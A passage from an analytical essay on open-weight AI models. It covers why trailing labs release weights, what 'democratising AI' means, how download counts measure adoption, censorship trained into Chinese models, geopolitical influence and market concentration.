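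The last step in Ball's argument is also the weakest. A file of weights is close to a public good, since anyone can copy it and one person's use takes nothing from another's. But the machines that run it are not a public good, and private companies would go on selling access to them even if a government had paid for the training. Makers of open models also did not need government funding in 2026, when Z.ai raised its $4 billion by selling shares. A year and a half after DeepSeek released R1, investment in the industry as a whole had not visibly fallen, and Wing put capital spending for 2026 at about $725 billion. Ball could fairly reply that he was describing a world in which open models dominate, and that they did not dominate in 2026.

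Bedor also mentions a more hostile version of the argument, from the business professor Scott Galloway, who accuses China of dumping AI as he says it dumped solar panels, selling cheaply until foreign competitors give up. Dumping pays only if the survivor can raise prices afterwards. A company that has released its weights can't do this with the same model, because anyone can keep hosting it, although the company could close its next model or charge hosts a fee. The Chinese companies also raised prices while they still had competitors.

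### Do companies open because they are behind?

Yang Zhilin predicted in 2024 that leaders would keep their models closed and laggards would release theirs. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, describes a similar incentive among software companies. It argues that a company has most to gain from releasing a program when the company is too small to compete in that market or has fallen behind the leader, and can profit from something else that the program makes more valuable. Netscape published the code of its web browser in 1998 while it was losing users to Microsoft.

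The changes in licences fit this view quite well. Moonshot asked for credit when K2 was a promising outsider and for money when K3 ranked third in the world. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and the stronger GLM-5.3 under its own licence. Z.ai's chairman, Liu Debing, expects the price of any given level of ability to keep falling, while models that can do new kinds of work keep their pricing power, Yicai reported. By that reasoning, a company should give away models whose abilities will soon be cheap and charge for those that can do new kinds of work. Meta did much the same when it published Muse Spark after launching Muse Wonder.

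Lambert's July 2026 ranking of the leading developers allows a rough test. Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second, and both kept their best models closed, which fits the view. The next six were Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Z.ai, Meta, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. Being behind was not enough to make them all open, since only Moonshot and Z.ai had released or promised the weights of the models he ranked. Alibaba had kept its best models closed when it was further behind, and had just promised to release the weights of its next one.

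Moonshot and Z.ai had neither the lead nor another way to reach customers. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI could put a second-rate model into products that people already used and run it in their own data centres. Moonshot needed other people's machines to run its models, and Z.ai needed foreign developers to take it seriously. A trailing company with plenty of users and computing power can keep its weights closed until it catches up.

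The other half of the view, that companies in the lead keep their weights closed, has no clear exception so far. No company has published the weights of a model that was plainly the best in the world. DeepSeek is the most likely to do so. It still uses the MIT licence, which lets any host sell its models without paying DeepSeek, and Liang has said that its strongest models will probably be open too. But he said this while accepting that DeepSeek was behind, when a closed model would have earned the company less than it would have earned a leader.

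## Who gains from open weights: users, rivals or states?

When a company releases its weights, other people gain a model they did not pay to train. AI leaders in China and the United States call this democratising AI, and officials in both countries hope it will win influence abroad. Open weights make AI cheaper and let people change it, but they give the public no say in what companies build. Chinese models have been the most downloaded since 2025, but there is much less evidence that their popularity has made other countries friendlier to China.

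### What "democratising AI" can mean

Researchers who write about "democratising" AI rarely explain the term. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on language processing and machine learning that used it, and found that 75% did not state a goal. In most of the others, the goal was to let more people use the technology without expertise. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger, Ovadya and colleagues list four things that AI companies mean by the term: wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of the profits, and wider influence over decisions. Critics of closed models often also want to stop a few firms from holding too much power.

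Open weights help users keep costs down. In one software engineering test, the open model GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks at an average cost of $3.99 per task, while the closed model Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41, according to 凤凰网. A closed model could be just as cheap, but its owner could raise the price more easily. Open models are harder to deploy, though. In Mozilla's survey of developers, they reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, blames a lack of good tools.

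Freedom to modify depends on the weights much more directly, and researchers value it. At the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one. But models with available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).

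Open weights don't give people a say in decisions about AI. Liang Wenfeng decides what DeepSeek trains and when to publish it, and the people who download its models have no part in either decision. Seger and colleagues point out that the public might prefer to restrict some models, as it restricts some medicines. A company that released such a model would widen access but override the public's preference. They therefore think democratic decisions about AI should come before wider access to it.

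A closed laboratory can also consult the public. Sam Altman has said he wants "the benefits of, access to, and governance of AGI" to be widely shared. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) cites two early attempts to consult the public, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI. In the second, about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a model whose weights Anthropic kept private. Both were modest steps, because the companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers.

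Sometimes a community gains control by being less open. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. If it had published everything for anyone to use, those communities would have lost their say over how others used their voices.

### Counting downloads

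Most claims about national leads in open models are based on Hugging Face downloads. Longpre and colleagues examined 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted one download per user per day and ignored models with fewer than 200 total downloads. To estimate recent popularity, they also limited the count to models less than a year old, because old software keeps downloading old models that nobody really uses.

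By this method, China narrowly overtook the United States in the year to August 2025, though each had less than a fifth of the total. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives much higher shares for both in a table from the same project. The most likely reason is that the table and the paper credit modified models differently. If a hobbyist compresses a Qwen model and uploads the smaller version, its downloads can count for the hobbyist or for Alibaba. The share of unaffiliated users falls from 33.8% in the paper to 13.9% in The Decoder's table, which suggests that the table credits the original developer.

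China was also ahead in later download counts. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March 2026 that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models, excluding other kinds such as image generators. It counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

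| Who counted | Period | What they counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | New models of all kinds, credited to the uploader | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Same project, in The Decoder | 2025 | New models of all kinds, probably credited to the original developer | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face | Year to March 2026 | Downloads on its platform | 41% | Less than China |
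| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | Leading language models | 56% | 35% |

Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads in Lambert and Brand's count, about four-fifths of China's total. Without them, China would have been far behind the United States instead of ahead.

### Why downloads are a weak measure of use

The most downloaded model on Hugging Face is all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Unlike Kimi or Llama, it is a small program that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare them. People and machines downloaded it 1.55 billion times in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, more than all the Chinese language models in Lambert and Brand's count combined. No model released in 2026 made the top 25, and thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022.

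Much of this traffic is automatic. A program may download a model every time it starts, or every time its developers test a change. Suppose a test script downloads a small model 1,000 times a day for a year, while a bank downloads Kimi K3 once and lets 50,000 employees use it. A raw count would show 365,000 downloads for the small model and one for Kimi. Longpre and colleagues' method would cut the small model's count to 365, but the bank would still count once. Download counts therefore overstate the use of small models and miss much of the use of large ones, which people mostly reach through a host.

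Even the download totals are uncertain. In the state-run Global Times, Zhang (2026) cited Hugging Face for more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months (*Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). 华尔街见闻's account of Hugging Face's summer report gave 2.045 billion for Qwen.

Lambert and Brand try to correct for size by comparing each model's downloads with the usual number for leading models in its size class. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the usual number, while DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer than usual. American open models, at least the good ones, are therefore more popular than the national totals suggest.

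Counting the tokens processed on a service such as OpenRouter comes closer to measuring use. Chinese models' share of open-model tokens there rose from 2.8% to a peak of 72.7% in the fourteen months to January 2026. Longpre and colleagues distrust this source because OpenRouter's customers are unusual and go there partly for models they can't easily get elsewhere. Lambert and Brand reply that all the available measures show the same trend. They are probably right about the direction, but the size of the lead is unknown. The lead is also only among open models, which are the smaller part of the market, since Longpre and colleagues cite research that closed models had 80% of use and 95% of revenue.

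### Start-ups, rivals and farmers

American start-ups are among the main beneficiaries of open weights, but nobody seems to know how many use Chinese ones. The venture capital firm Sequoia writes in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that the majority "seem to be" using Chinese weights somewhere in their products. It cites no survey, and the use could be as minor as a small Qwen model that sorts emails. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open models from all countries handled nearly a third of the AI requests on Vercel, an American platform for web developers, in June 2026.

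The evidence from South Korea is better. Rockbridge Network Korea, a South Korean think tank, examined 1,845 models that the country's accounts published on Hugging Face from January to August 2026. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports that developers built 49.3% of them on Chinese models, 35.9% on American ones and 14.9% on South Korean ones. The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023. However, these shares count every published model equally, whether it is a student's experiment or a bank's new assistant.

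Rivals also benefit, because a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights saves American competitors some of the cost of catching up with it. 华尔街见闻 reported that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that Americans released in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models that had been fine-tuned, compressed or adapted to particular chips.

In poorer countries, the best examples of useful open weights are small models. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without any signal, because the model fits on the phone. A hosted model would not work there, and Kimi K3 is too large for any phone. A farming service might still use a large model to help train its small one, but it would not need the large model's weights if the provider's terms allowed it to do this through an API.

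Users also depend on the developer for the next version. Hugging Face found that interest in a new model lasts about six weeks on average, which suggests that many users soon want a better one. Beijing's proposed export controls have made this dependence more worrying for users abroad. Switzerland has gone furthest to avoid it. A public consortium there trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Few countries could afford to train a frontier model this way.

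### Censorship in the weights

A Chinese company can censor a model's answers with a filter on its own service that deletes replies about, say, the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. It can also train the model to refuse questions about the massacre or to give the government's line. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the effects of that training but not the filter.

The American testing centre CAISI found evidence of such training in September 2025. In its tests, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, so it had an interest in the result, but anyone with the weights can repeat the test.

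Users can remove much of this training. To make its uncensored version of R1, Perplexity had experts identify about 300 censored topics, then fine-tuned the model on some 40,000 prompts about them. It reported that the model answered freely afterwards and reasoned as well as before. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), by Can Rager and colleagues, tested a smaller Perplexity model with 70 billion parameters. The model stayed largely uncensored at full precision, but a compressed copy gave some of the official answers again. Fine-tuning probably changes many weights only slightly, and compression can undo small changes by rounding the weights. This matters because people who run large models at home nearly always compress them.

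Retraining also works best on topics that someone has thought to list, and a slightly slanted summary of a trade dispute is harder to notice than a refusal to discuss Tiananmen. Users of a closed model have even less protection, since they can neither inspect its weights nor retrain them freely. The many people who use Chinese models only to write software may rarely encounter political censorship, which would also make the models less useful as propaganda.

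### Does adoption bring influence?

In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026), Lauryn Williams of CSIS, a Washington think tank, fears that the United States has bet its leadership on frontier models and may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes how this could happen. It argues that wide adoption helps Chinese laboratories improve their models, which brings more adoption.

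Like Z.ai with GLM, Alibaba gets little of this feedback from companies that run Qwen on their own machines. Its American rivals can also read what others publish about Qwen and study the same models derived from it.

How much ground the United States is losing also depends on the type of work. Open Chinese models nearly match the best closed models at ordinary programming. But in a test of scientific computing tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, while most of the other open models scored below 10%. V4.1 Flash isn't the largest Chinese model, so the comparison is a little unfair. Still, a country could supply most of the world's everyday AI and remain well behind in AI for scientific discovery.

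Leads in adoption have not lasted long so far. In January 2024, developers built 58% of new derivatives on European models, mainly those of the French company Mistral. By February 2026, the European share had fallen to 4% and China's had reached 70%. Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% to none in the published figures within a year. Europe's brief lead does not seem to have given it much influence over AI. China's could last longer because more Chinese companies release strong models, but their users can switch to other models just as easily.

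Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese technology might come to view China more favorably, and that Qwen's users might send business to Chinese cloud companies. Nobody appears to have measured either effect. General opinion surveys can't settle the matter. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that views of China had improved in many of the 25 countries it polled, but President Trump's tariffs could explain that at least as well as DeepSeek could.

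South Korea's example is not encouraging for Beijing, because it suggests that using a country's models need not lead to choosing it as a partner. South Korean developers build on Chinese models more than on any others. Yet the government has chosen five national champions to build domestic models, and in March 2026 the country announced a data-centre partnership with the American start-up Reflection AI.

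The clearest gains are in reputation and the laboratories' sales. By February 2026 DeepSeek was the most followed organisation on Hugging Face and Qwen was fourth, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists prestige and geopolitical influence as just one of five reasons for the releases, alongside low training costs and a wish to undercut American laboratories.

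Open weights are also a poor tool for putting pressure on other countries. According to Just Security, American technology policy has long relied on controlling access to things that others need, such as advanced chips. With open weights, China could withhold only its next model, because foreign governments could keep copies of the last one. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, still want Washington to support American open models, to counter the influence China hopes to gain. Cheap access and more choice for allies would be good reasons to do that even if China never gained that influence.

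### Power in a few closed laboratories

China Daily's editorial *Open-source genie to be let out of bottle* (2026) accuses OpenAI, Anthropic and Google of using safety as an excuse. It argues that closed models let "a handful of companies decide who gets access to transformative AI". But the Chinese state, which owns the newspaper, blocks ChatGPT and is drafting controls on its own companies' models, which is inconsistent with the editorial's support for dispersing power. The accusation about safety also ignores the sales that Anthropic and OpenAI gave up by delaying their most dangerous models.

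Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that if learning flows in only one direction, economic value will collect with whoever owns the learning infrastructure, 龙 reported. He meant that a company that sends all its work to one provider teaches that provider how its business works. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face makes a similar point about relying on a "black box" API that the customer doesn't control. Both men's companies sell alternatives to relying on a single closed provider, since Microsoft hosts models from many developers and Hugging Face depends on open ones.

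Closed laboratories can answer that hosting a model also gives many people access to it, as OpenAI did when it launched its API in 2020. By October 2025, according to Altman, 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, many of them free and on ordinary phones. Someone with a cheap phone and a question about a medical bill gains more from that service than from weights that need a room full of servers to run. If democratising AI means getting more people to use it, OpenAI has a good claim to have done more than any company that releases weights.

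But wide access is less secure when it is at the provider's discretion, because either the company or its government can cut users off. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated. In 2026 the government forced Fable offline.

Open models are concentrated too. Economists measure concentration by squaring each company's share of a market and adding up the results, so that a monopoly scores 1. In February 2026 Qwen was the basis of 69% of new derivatives and Llama of 11%, which gives

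0.69² + 0.11² ≈ 0.49

before adding anyone else. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 0.18. Longpre and colleagues likewise found that concentration among open models fell for years and began to rise again in 2025.

Alibaba's 69% share gives it less power than the same share of a closed-model market would, because releasing weights weakens a developer's control over its existing users. But releasing weights does much less to expand who can train the next model, since only a few companies and governments have the necessary chips and money.
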